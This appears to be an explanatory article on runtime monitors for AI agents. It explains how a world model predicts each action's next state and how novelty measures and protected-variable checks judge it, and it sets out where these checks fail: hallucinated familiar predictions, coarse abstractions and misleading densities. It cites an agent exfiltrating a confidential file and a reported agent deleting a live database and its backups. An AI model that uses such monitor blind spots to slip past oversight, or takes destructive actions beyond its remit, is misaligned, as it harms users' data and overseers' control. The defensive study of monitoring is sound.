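# Detecting unfamiliar predicted states and judging whether they threaten protected variables

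## The monitor, the predicted next state and the protected variables

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer system by running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other programs. A monitor is a separate program between the agent and that system. It examines each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it on for closer examination. The design goes back to the "reference monitor" in J. P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force.

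A monitor cannot judge a command from its text alone, because the command's effect depends on the state of the system when it runs. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Tether* with three shell commands. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor should allow the first and deny the second. The monitor therefore needs to check the state an action leads to, which requires a description of the system before and after the action.

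### The file server and its variables

The state is the set of values, at one moment, of all the variables that the monitor tracks. For example, an agent might tidy a company's file server by moving old folders to an archive, removing duplicates and freeing up space. The monitor tracks the location of each folder, the sharing settings (who can open what), the storage in use, the status of the backups, and the payroll table, which is in a small database on the same server.

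Some of these variables are protected, which means the agent may not change them without permission or must keep them within stated limits. On this server, the agent may not change the payroll table unless the finance office agrees. At least one complete backup less than a day old must exist on a separate disk, and only the support team may read the customer folder. The agent may change the other variables freely.

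A state may also need to include some history. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes the state as a compact representation of the run so far. In its example, an agent tries to issue a refund before the required check of the return receipt, and the monitor blocks the refund because the state contains no record of the check. Similarly, the monitor needs to record the finance office's permission to distinguish an authorised correction to the payroll table from an unauthorised one, since both lead to the same predicted table.

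### One monitoring cycle

A transition is the step from one state to the next that an action brings about. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give a formal version of the monitoring cycle. S is the set of possible states and T the set of tool calls, each of which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. A transition function Δ: S × T → S gives the state that follows a call. A policy Π: S → {Allow, Block} sorts states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. When the agent proposes call t in state s, the monitor does the following:

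1. It suspends the call, so that nothing has happened yet.
2. It computes the predicted next state, s′ = Δ(s, t).
3. It evaluates Π(s′).
4. If the result is Allow, the call runs and s′ becomes the current state. If the result is Block, the monitor discards s′, keeps s, and returns feedback so that the agent can try something else.

Suppose that each folder on the file server inherits the sharing settings of the folder that contains it. The agent proposes to move the 2021 invoices folder into the archive. Only the folder's location differs in the predicted state, and the protected variables keep their values, so the move goes ahead. The agent then proposes to move the customer folder into "Shared projects", which every employee can open. The command looks much like the previous one, but in the predicted state the customer folder has 400 readers instead of the support team's 12, so Π returns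 Block.

Refusing an action has consequences, and they can be considerable. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, treats a blocked action as a "no-op", an action with no outside effect, which makes blocking safe as long as nothing has already gone wrong. Ray notes that this simplification leaves out delays, retries and anything the agent does differently after a refusal. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran agents on digital office work with and without a predictive check before every eligible action. With the check, the average number of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) rose from about 135,000 to about 850,000 per task, including both the repeated predictions and the revised proposals.

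### The world model

The world model supplies Δ. In its simplest form it is a set of hand-written rules. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assign each shell command to one of five rules about sensitive data. A copy is sensitive if the original was, a merged file if any of its sources was, and a redacted file if its source was and the redaction failed. The other two rules cover new files, which start out either clean or sensitive. In their example, an agent redacts file a, joins the result to file b, copies the joined file and sends the copy to an outside vendor. Applying the rules in order shows whether the copy is sensitive before it is sent.

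The rules also work with uncertain inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a 0.9 chance that a is sensitive and a 0.2 chance that b is, and the redaction tool fails one time in ten. The redacted file is then sensitive with a probability of at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1, and the joined file with a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the three facts are independent, the joined file's probability is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A company that blocks transfers at 30 percent or more would block this one if it used the worst-case figure of 0.3, but allow it if it assumed independence.

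Hand-written rules soon leave cases uncovered when an agent can use any software, so other world models learn the transitions from data. Zhao and colleagues trace this approach from Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained agents on runs generated by a learned model, to the present use of language models as predictors. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the predictor in a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer. The model receives the contents of the current screen, the candidate action, the task and the safety policies, and predicts in ordinary language the next screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task. Tether mostly avoids prediction by running the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holding back network requests and recording the changes. It then commits or discards the changes.

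A world model of any form is useful only if it matches the real system. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly assumes that whenever the model's state is not forbidden, the real state it represents is safe. Without this assumption, a proof about the model would not apply to the server.

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, shows how a wrong prediction can hide a threat to protected variables. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, relays the founder's account from April 2026. A coding agent ran into a credentials problem and deleted a storage volume, assuming this would affect only the test environment. The call removed the live database and the recent backups, which were on the same volume, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also reports.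 A monitor whose transition rule contained the same mistaken assumption would have predicted the loss of only the test volume, with live data and backups unchanged, and allowed the call.

### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

Once it has a predicted state, the monitor must still establish whether that state is unfamiliar, meaning too unlike the states in its records, and whether it could change a protected variable. Measures of novelty deal with unfamiliarity. Dependency analysis, which traces which variables affect which others, deals with the threat to protected variables. The two properties occur in every combination:

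| | Leaves the protected variables alone | Threatens a protected variable |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | Last month's invoices are in the archive, as in every earlier month. | All employees can read the customer folder, as they could for some weeks last year after an unnoticed mistake. |
| **Unfamiliar state** | Storage use is lower than ever before, because the agent has removed thousands of duplicate videos. | The payroll database is on a new type of network drive that the backup program does not cover. |

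A match with a recorded state shows only that the state has occurred before. The open customer folder, for example, is in the records only because nobody noticed the error at the time.

There is a similar confusion in research on neural networks, where monitors for classifiers often flag inputs that are unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that scoring very well on this task can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by these scores does not identify the one that best catches the network's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) gives one reason: classifiers are rarely perfect, so the training data often contain examples that the network gets wrong. A classifier's error differs from a change to the payroll table, but familiarity does not guarantee safety in either case.

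Chen and colleagues write that "state prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction", because judging an outcome also takes an explicit policy. In their example, an agent cleans out log files. The prediction of an empty log folder may be correct, and the state itself quite ordinary, but the harm appears only when a later audit has nothing to trace. On the file server, a monitor that checks protected variables would miss this harm because nobody listed the logs as protected.

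Road-vehicle engineers already use a similar four-way division. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard's goal is to minimise the class of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and mitigating it moves it from unsafe to safe. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses the standard's point that the number of scenarios in a class does not measure its risk. If the file server went through a thousand new but harmless folder arrangements for every one that endangered the backups, the dangerous one would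 still matter more.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a harmless state that the monitor flags, and a miss is a harmful state that it doesn't flag. Ray defines the false-alarm rate as α = P(flag | no violation) and the miss rate as β = P(no flag | violation). Both rates are defined by harm, not novelty. If the monitor flags the record-low storage use as unfamiliar, that is a false alarm because the state is harmless, even though it is unfamiliar.

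Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. It caught all 344 attacks and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. These figures cover only runs in which the system could trace every action. In 50 of the 74 cases, the agent had edited a protected system file although the task did not call for it, and Sistla and colleagues think those alarms were justified. Whether an alarm counts as false therefore depends partly on who labels the run. Another 17 cases came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not anyone uses their contents. Similarly, a tidying agent that looks for duplicates everywhere would set off a rule against reading the payroll files.

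Researchers count false alarms in different ways. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report the share of blocked actions that were actual violations. By that measure, the Tether result is 344 out of 418, or 82 percent. This share would fall if the test set contained fewer attacks, even if the monitor behaved the same way.

### Why no list of states is complete

There are too many possible states to list each one in advance with a verdict. Forty folders, each with private, staff-only or public sharing, have 3⁴⁰ possible combinations of settings, about 12 billion billion, before counting locations, storage and backups. A server that checked one combination per second would need about 385 billion years to get through them all.

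Actions are also open-ended. In Ray's formal model, file names, amounts and message texts can come from an infinite set. Real agents also write and run scripts on the spot, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues say makes their actions "impossible to model in advance".

A list can also omit a variable entirely. Tether does not model what happens inside background processes or database queries, and the payroll table is in a database. Sistla and colleagues handle such cases with a stricter policy that blocks all database access. This protects the table but would also block a correction that the finance office had approved. No policy on file access and data flows will catch malicious code changes in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

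An abstraction is a rule that reduces each state to a few features. It treats states with the same features as one, which leaves few enough states for a monitor to store. If the only feature it keeps about the customer folder is whether it is shared, then a folder with 12 readers and a folder with 400 look the same.

ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate known driving scenarios explicitly and to show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It does not require a complete list of scenarios. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must also set up monitoring for when the vehicles are on the road. The file server's monitor will also encounter states that nobody has listed, and its designers must decide beforehand how it handles them.

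## What counts as a state the monitor has not seen

The monitor must recognise an unlisted state before it can treat that state differently. It does this by comparing the predicted state with the reference set, the states it recorded in earlier runs. Neural network researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection because they compare new inputs with the distribution of the training data (which inputs occurred, and how often).

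Different ways of making the comparison can give different results for the same state. The two unfamiliar file-server states in the earlier table show this. The harmless one has record-low storage use, and the dangerous one has the payroll database on a new type of drive outside the backup.

### Four definitions of novelty

Let R be the reference set and φ the abstraction. Under the simplest definition, a predicted state s′ is unseen if φ(s′) does not exactly match φ(r) for any r in R. Suppose φ keeps two features: whether storage use is above 80 percent, and which type of drive holds each database. The low-storage state then matches many earlier ones, while the payroll state matches none. If φ instead kept storage use to the nearest gigabyte and left out the drive types, the low-storage state would be unseen and the payroll state would count as familiar.

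A distance test can treat a state as familiar without an exact match. The monitor represents each state as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and classifies s′ as novel if its distance to the k-th nearest record exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose each variable has one coordinate between 0 and 1. Storage use has ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 and is now 0.31, so the low-storage state is at least 0.29 away from every record. The new drive type changes one coordinate by 0.1. With τ = 0.2, the monitor flags the harmless low-storage state but not the dangerous state with the new drive type.

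The result depends on the scale of each coordinate. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) lists several measures, including the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each difference by the spread of the records in that direction. If storage use has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the low-storage state is 8.2 standard deviations away. The drive coordinate has hardly ever changed, so its standard deviation might be 0.005, which puts the payroll state 20 standard deviations away. Both states now stand out, and the dangerous payroll state stands out more than the low-storage state.

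A density model estimates the probability p(s′) of each state, and a state counts as novel if p(s′) is below a limit ε. In a simple model, the server has 40 folders, each independently in its usual setting with probability 0.9 and in one other setting with probability 0.1. The most ordinary state, with every folder in its usual setting, then has a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5 percent, so ε must depend on the number of variables. If the model reserves a chance of 1 in 10,000 for an unknown drive type, the payroll state is about 10,000 times less probable than the ordinary one. But a state with five folders in their less usual setting is 9⁵, or about 59,000, times less probable than the ordinary one. Any limit that flags the payroll state therefore also flags this one, which may be harmless.

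The last definition counts a state as novel if it produces a pattern of active and inactive neurons, in a chosen layer of a neural network, that never occurred in training. A neuron is active if its output is above zero. A layer of 20 neurons has up to 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. Suppose the network predicts how long the nightly backup will take. Record-low storage may well produce a new pattern, but the payroll state will not if the network has learned to ignore the drive type, since every neuron then behaves as before. This definition is exact matching applied to an abstraction learned in training.

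### Unix system calls in 1996

Exact matching was used early in computer security. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) wanted to detect break-ins without knowing the method of attack beforehand. They modelled their approach on the immune system, which responds to foreign material it has never encountered. They tested it mainly on sendmail, a mail program that ran with full access to the machine.

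"A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" builds a database of a program's normal behavior from its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, read it, reserve memory and so on. The database leaves out the arguments, such as the name of the file. For each call, it stores which calls followed one place later, two places later, and so on, up to the length of a sliding window. In the paper's example, the normal sequence has eight calls and the window extends three places ahead. Replacing one call with another produces four pairs that are not in the database, out of a possible 18, a mismatch rate of 22 percent.

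To build the full database, the group sent 112 artificial messages that varied in length, content, forwarding and other respects. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, only about 1,500 database entries. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls of a run. The group estimated that the database covered one in two million possible patterns, which left many unseen patterns that an attack might produce.

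| Behaviour compared with the normal database | Mismatches, window of six |
|---|---|
| Other programs, such as a file listing or a web server | 4.8 to 32.1% |
| Attack that appends text to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows a memory buffer, four runs | 1.5 to 4.2% |
| Attack on the printing program (compared with its own database) | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
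| Two attacks that failed | 0.4 and 1.7% |
| Two users who forward mail to each other endlessly | 1.8% |

Every attack left mismatches, but a threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also flag the forwarding loop, which is a nuisance but not a break-in. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and kept adding normal patterns to the database until the test messages produced no mismatches, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary mail. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from a live user environment as well (*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, 1998).

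The method's designers also named intrusions it could miss. It would almost certainly miss an intruder who grabs a file just before the program restricts access to it, because the program itself makes only its normal calls. It would probably miss someone who uses another person's account. A file-server monitor that recorded only the order of commands would have the same weakness, because it would record both moving the invoices and moving the customer folder as "move".

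### Fine and coarse abstractions

With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose the file server's monitor keeps n = 5:

- whether a complete backup less than a day old exists on a separate disk;
- whether only the support team can read the customer folder;
- whether the payroll table is unchanged since the last approved edit;
- whether storage use is above 80 percent;
- whether the backup program covers every drive that holds a database.

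Five binary features give 32 possible states. After 10,000 observations, the monitor averages more than 300 records per state, and if all 32 are equally likely, it has almost certainly seen every one. It can store a verdict for each state. But it cannot detect changes outside the five features, such as the removal of log files that a later audit will need.

With n = 30 there are 1,073,741,824 states, and 10,000 observations cover fewer than one in 100,000 of them. If all states are equally likely, the next one will almost certainly be new, and there is less than a 5 percent chance that any two of the observations match. The monitor would flag nearly every state, so its alarms would carry almost no information.

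Real features are less evenly spread. Suppose each of the 30 is in its usual position 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then all 30 are in their usual positions in 74 percent of observations, and exactly one is out of position in another 22 percent. After 10,000 observations, the chance that the next state is unseen is about 1.9 percent. How often the features vary matters more here than how many there are. A single constantly changing feature, such as the exact time or the number of free bytes, makes every state unseen.

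Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the effect on recordings from wearable motion sensors. Their measure is the probability that the next state has fewer than τ examples in the data:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than τ records

The first description of the 1,533 five-second recordings had 14 states, one for each activity, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. B(τ) rose with each refinement and reached about 95 percent at τ = 5 under a still finer description. It was also about 95 percent for the main diagnoses of 275 hospital admissions, and the paper concludes that the problem is general.

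The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pal and colleagues chose how finely to divide the states, and a finer division always raises B(τ). They also estimated each state's probability by its share of the records, so states that never occurred add nothing to B(τ). They propose a variant of the measure that may be more useful to a monitor. It multiplies each state's probability by a weight for how serious an error would be, so a rarely recorded state of the backups counts for more than a rarely recorded state of the video folder.

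A monitor can avoid the explosion of states by checking features separately. Thirty binary features have only 60 values between them, and the monitor will soon have seen them all. But it will then no longer detect new combinations. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars that reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck. The cars had detected the lights correctly, and trucks are ordinary too. The researchers recreated such scenes in a driving simulator, along with billboards that showed stop signs, and the simulated car stopped somewhere unsafe in every case. On the file server, the payroll database may often have been on drive C, and drive C may often have been outside the backup while it held only videos. Both facts are familiar, but together they put the payroll data at risk.

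Checking pairs of features is a compromise. Thirty features form 435 pairs with four combinations each, or 1,740 entries, which would include the combination of the payroll database and the uncovered drive. Forrest and colleagues' database also stores pairs, so it accepts a window of calls that never occurred as a whole if each pair in it did. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simplifies further, reducing recorded runs of AI agents to one state for each kind of activity plus a starting state, so an agent with 12 kinds of activity has 13 states. The model depends only on how often one activity directly follows another. In the Tether example, the agent would be in the state "upload" after both of the identical uploads, although only the second sent out confidential data.

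### The chance that the next state is unseen

At τ = 1, Pal and colleagues' measure is the chance that the next state has no record at all. The monitor can estimate this chance without knowing how many states exist. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of states recorded exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of observations, n. If the file server's records contain 10,000 observations and 240 states that occur once, the estimate is

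f₁ / n = 240 / 10,000 = 2.4 percent.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula by removing each observation from the records in turn and treating it as the next one. Its state is missing from the other 9,999 observations exactly when it was the only record of that state. This is true of 240 of the 10,000 observations.

*Forking* (2026) gives the underlying identity. If state y has probability p, it occurs exactly once in n + 1 independent observations with probability (n + 1) · p · (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing over all states and dividing by n + 1 gives the sum of p · (1 − p)ⁿ. Each term is the probability that a state is absent from the first n observations and appears in the next. The expected share of observations whose state appears only once among n + 1 therefore equals the chance of seeing a new state after n observations.

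Any one set of records can differ from the average, especially a small one. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when to stop repeating a clustering calculation, warns that relying on it alone risks stopping too early. If a file-server monitor had 20 observations and no state recorded exactly once, the estimate would be zero, and its designers might wrongly conclude that the reference set was complete.

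A confidence bound is safer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives one that holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

chance of an unseen state ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For the file server with δ = 0.05, the second term is 5.1 percent, so the chance is at most about 7.5 percent. This bound covers a single check at a time fixed beforehand. If it must hold at all 100 checks with the same number of observations, the 4 in the formula becomes 400 and the bound rises to 9.6 percent.

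That work used the bound as a baseline for estimating how often an AI system would fail in a way that testers had not yet seen. It drew sessions at random from a fixed collection of 4,961, which made it possible to calculate the true figure and compare the estimate with it. Random drawing also made the observations independent, as the formula requires. The steps of one agent run are not independent. For example, after the agent moves one of the 40 folders, the other 39 are where they were before.

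Pananjady and colleagues give an example in which repeated states make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. At each step, a system stays in its current state with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a state picked at random from a very large number. With p = 0.1, most states occur several times in a row, so few occur only once, and the estimate averages at most 10 percent. But the system has visited so few of its states that a fresh, independent observation would have at least a 75 percent chance of being a state not yet seen. More data of the same kind does not remove the error as long as the number of states stays large enough relative to the amount of data.

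The next step may repeat the current state, so it differs from a fresh observation. The estimate can fail for the next step too. In an example from *Next-token functional estimation* (2026), every state lasts at least two steps. Only the first and last states of the record can appear just once, because the recording may cut them short, so the estimate is never more than 2/n. If a state lasts ten steps on average and there are far more states than observations, the true chance that the next step is unseen is about 10 percent. The same problem arises for a file-server monitor that saves the state every second while each move takes ten seconds.

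Pananjady and colleagues' correction leaves out a window of neighbouring steps along with each observation, so that the observation is compared only with distant ones. The window must be longer than the influence of the system's earlier states lasts. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025) develops an estimator for a wider class of dependent sequences and for states that occurred any given number of times.

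For separate agent runs, the natural window is the whole run. Suppose the 10,000 observations come from 100 runs, and another 1,200 observations show states that occur several times but only within one run. A new run would probably miss all of these states. The estimated chance that a state from a new run is one the monitor has not seen is then (240 + 1,200) / 10,000, or 14.4 percent, six times the original 2.4 percent. This estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a new task or a different agent could suddenly make that false.

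### Why a high probability does not mean familiar

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that defining "unfamiliar" as low probability fails badly on images, even though this definition seems closest to the word's everyday meaning. They trained Glow, a network that calculates a density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

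Scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher density. New photographs of animals and vehicles, the kind of image the network was trained on, averaged 3.46, while the unfamiliar house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits per image lower on average. A network trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits. Two other types of density model had the same fault, and averaging five separately trained networks did not help. However, a network trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to animals and vehicles. Images of a single colour received the highest densities.

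Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of the pixel values. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the training data, near the centre where the density is high. They confirmed that making images greyer, which reduces their variation, raises their density. Their derivation relies on a rough approximation and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but both the restricted and full versions made the same error.

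In high dimensions, the densest point can be far from almost all real data. Suppose a state consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each following a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every measurement is 0, but almost all real states lie about √1,000, or 32, units from that point. On the file server, a state with every folder empty and every setting at its default could get a high density for the same reason, even though it would mean that the agent had deleted everything.

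One response is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) summarise a rival explanation of the failure by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), who argue that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to cause it, even when foreign and familiar data do not overlap. If house numbers lie in a dense region of the true distribution, even a perfect density model would fail, but if they lie outside that distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, so the fault is in the training.

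Density also depends on the scale used to measure the state. Suppose the amount of data that an action deletes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 gigabyte. On a scale in gigabytes, a deletion of 1 megabyte has a density of 0.999 and a deletion of 1 gigabyte has a density of 0.368. On a logarithmic scale, the densities are 0.001 and 0.368. Changing only the scale therefore reverses which deletion looks more probable.

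Plain density was still out of favour in 2025 and 2026, despite these two explanations. Garov and Chaudhuri write that density methods often do worse than methods based on a classifier's outputs, and can take more resources to train. Pal and colleagues' 2026 list of common detectors includes classifier confidence, a related "energy" score and the Mahalanobis distance, but not plain density. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to work that got better results by training on examples of foreign data or by combining several models into a different score. Anyone who uses density in a monitor should at least test the monitor on very simple states, such as the emptied server, before trusting it.

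### When a detector can learn the difference at all

All of these detectors learn only from familiar examples. Fang and colleagues asked when that can work. In their set-up, a detector learns from n independent familiar inputs and is then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share α is foreign. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate as n grows, for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration. The lowest possible rate is that of the best detector of the chosen type, such as networks of a given size.

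Detection is not learnable if any pair of distributions can occur, because the two may overlap, so that the same state can be familiar or foreign. Suppose 10 percent of the familiar states and 10 percent of the foreign ones are the same state x, and the detector gets everything else right. Its error rate is 0.1 × (1 − α) if it flags x and 0.1 × α if it accepts x, where α is the share of all states that are foreign. The better choice depends on α, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain no foreign examples. The open customer folder is such a case if the company wants the monitor to treat it as foreign, because it also appears in the records for some weeks last year.

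Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap. In this setting, detection with standard neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is suitable and large enough.

A file server with 30 yes-or-no features meets the condition because it has a finite number of possible states, 2³⁰. Exact matching is a suitable detector here because it never accepts a foreign state, since none is in the records, and its false alarms disappear as the records fill up. But the guarantee is about what happens as the number of observations, n, grows without limit. With 10,000 observations and equally likely states, the monitor would still raise a false alarm on 99.999 percent of familiar states.

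The results are more encouraging when every foreign input is at least some distance τ from every familiar one. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector in a bounded region then becomes reliable with enough data. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a detector that accepts everything within τ of a recorded example. It never accepts a foreign input, since none can be that close, and its false alarms disappear as recorded examples accumulate. Designers can calculate beforehand how many examples they need only if the familiar region has a known maximum size, but the detector will eventually become reliable either way.

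Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class of detectors is simple enough and contains a perfect detector. In their counterexample, each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, and no finite set of familiar numbers is enough to identify the exception. They also proved that familiar and unfamiliar inputs need no gap between them if they never overlap and one of their distributions is smooth enough, with a known limit on how sharply its density can change.

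Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones remain hard to detect. Fang and colleagues call a theory of when detecting them is feasible an open question, and say that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In the longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and Li point out that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. For the file server, the doubtful assumption is that there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar states. A customer folder open to 400 people differs from its usual state in one setting out of hundreds, so in many embeddings it will be very close to a state the monitor has recorded thousands of times.

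## When the next state is predicted rather than observed

Before an action runs, the monitor can measure the novelty of the next state only from the world model's prediction of it. That prediction is least reliable where data are missing, so the model can predict a familiar-looking state in an unfamiliar situation.

Suppose the file server's world model is a neural network trained on recorded moves. In every recorded database move, the backup program covered the destination drive. The agent now proposes to move the payroll database to the new type of network drive, which the backup program does not cover. The network has no examples of such a move but still predicts a next state, and the prediction that best fits its training data is a payroll database in a new location with a working backup. The monitor classifies this state as familiar, because it matches many records, and harmless. It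 allows the move, and later backups leave out the payroll table.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the same effect with a simulated car that must stay out of two areas. The training data contained no runs in which the car entered one of them. When the world model predicted the result of steering into that area, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A monitor that checked only the last image would detect nothing unusual, because the car would be in an ordinary position.

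*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) calls such predictions hallucinations and distinguishes two kinds. Some predicted states can't be reached from the current state by any action, such as a scene in which an object appears from nowhere. Others can be reached, but not by the action in question. The payroll prediction is of the second kind, because the database would keep its backup if the agent moved it to a drive that the program covers.

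Their detector learns from real transitions which states can follow which. In two simulated navigation tasks, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so random guessing would score 0.5. The detector ignores the action, and Alrasheed and colleagues found that also checking whether the action fits the transition helped little. On the file server, such a detector would probably miss the payroll error, because databases often move and keep their backups.

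### Three signals of an unreliable prediction

A monitor can look for trouble in three places: the predicted state, the model's confidence in it, and the state that follows in reality.

| Signal | What the monitor compares | Available before the action runs? | Result for the payroll move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the predicted state | The prediction and the reference set | Yes | Low, because the prediction looks ordinary |
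| Uncertainty of the prediction | Several models' predictions for the same state and action | Yes | High if the models disagree about the backup, low if they share the same wrong assumption |
| Prediction error | The prediction and the observed state | No | High, once a backup report shows that the payroll table is missing |

Prediction error comes too late to stop the action that caused it, but the monitor can use it to judge the next one. Tether's disposable copy lets a monitor observe a result before the change is final, but the copy must include every part of the system where something could go wrong. A copy of the file system would show the payroll database on its new drive, but not that tonight's backup will skip that drive.

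### Epistemic uncertainty and chance

A model can be uncertain about the next state because the outcome depends on chance or because it has too few examples. More data would reduce the second kind, called epistemic uncertainty. A common way to measure it is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions, which should be similar where data are plentiful but may differ where data are missing.

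Suppose five models predict whether tonight's backup will include the payroll table. For the usual drive, all five give a probability of 0.9, because the network connection fails one night in ten. For the new drive, three models give a probability of 1 and two give 0. Seo and colleagues use a formula that separates these cases:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which measures how spread out a prediction is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is −log₂(p² + (1 − p)²) bits. For the usual drive, the average prediction is 0.9, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. Each separate prediction has the same entropy, so u is 0. For the new drive, the average prediction is 0.6, with an entropy of 0.94 bits, but each separate prediction is certain and has an entropy of 0, so u is 0.94 bits.

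A monitor that used only the entropy of the average would also raise its score for the ordinary risk of a network failure. But the formula also gives u = 0 if all five models predict with probability 1 that a backup on the new drive will succeed. Agreement between models is evidence of a good prediction only if missing data would have made them disagree.

### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues built a safety filter for robots, UNISafe, around this measure. Its world model does not predict camera images directly. It compresses them into a latent state z, a list of numbers, and predicts how z changes. UNISafe works as follows:

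1. The world model learns from recorded runs, including some failures. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to give negative values to failures, such as a toppled block, and positive values to other states.
2. An ensemble of separate networks predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action. Their disagreement, calculated with the formula above, is the uncertainty u.
3. Familiar runs that the designers held back from training supply a threshold ε, by a method called conformal calibration. UNISafe treats a prediction as unreliable if u exceeds ε.
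4. UNISafe adds u to the state, which becomes (z, u), and gives it the safety margin min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative in a known failure and also when the prediction is unreliable, so both count as failures.
5. A calculation called reachability analysis finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid a negative margin. It gives each state a value V which, apart from a discount factor, is the smaller of the state's own margin and the best V that any action leads to next.
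6. When the robot's controller proposes an action, UNISafe predicts the next state. The action runs if V is above a small limit. Otherwise, UNISafe replaces it with the action that leads to the highest V.

In step 4, suppose ℓ(z) = 0.5, ε = 1, u = 1.3 and κ = 1. The predicted scene looks safe, but the margin is min{0.5, −0.3} = −0.3, so UNISafe treats the scene as a failure.

Step 5 can stop an action even when the monitor can reliably predict its immediate result. Suppose the file-server agent is about to convert the payroll database to a new format before moving it. The monitor can predict the conversion well, and the converted database has a margin of 0.5. From there, the agent can only continue to the new drive or convert the database back, and the monitor has no data on either action. If their values are −0.2 and −0.1, the converted state has V = min{0.5, −0.1} = −0.1. The monitor therefore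 stops the agent before the conversion, while the database is still in a familiar format.

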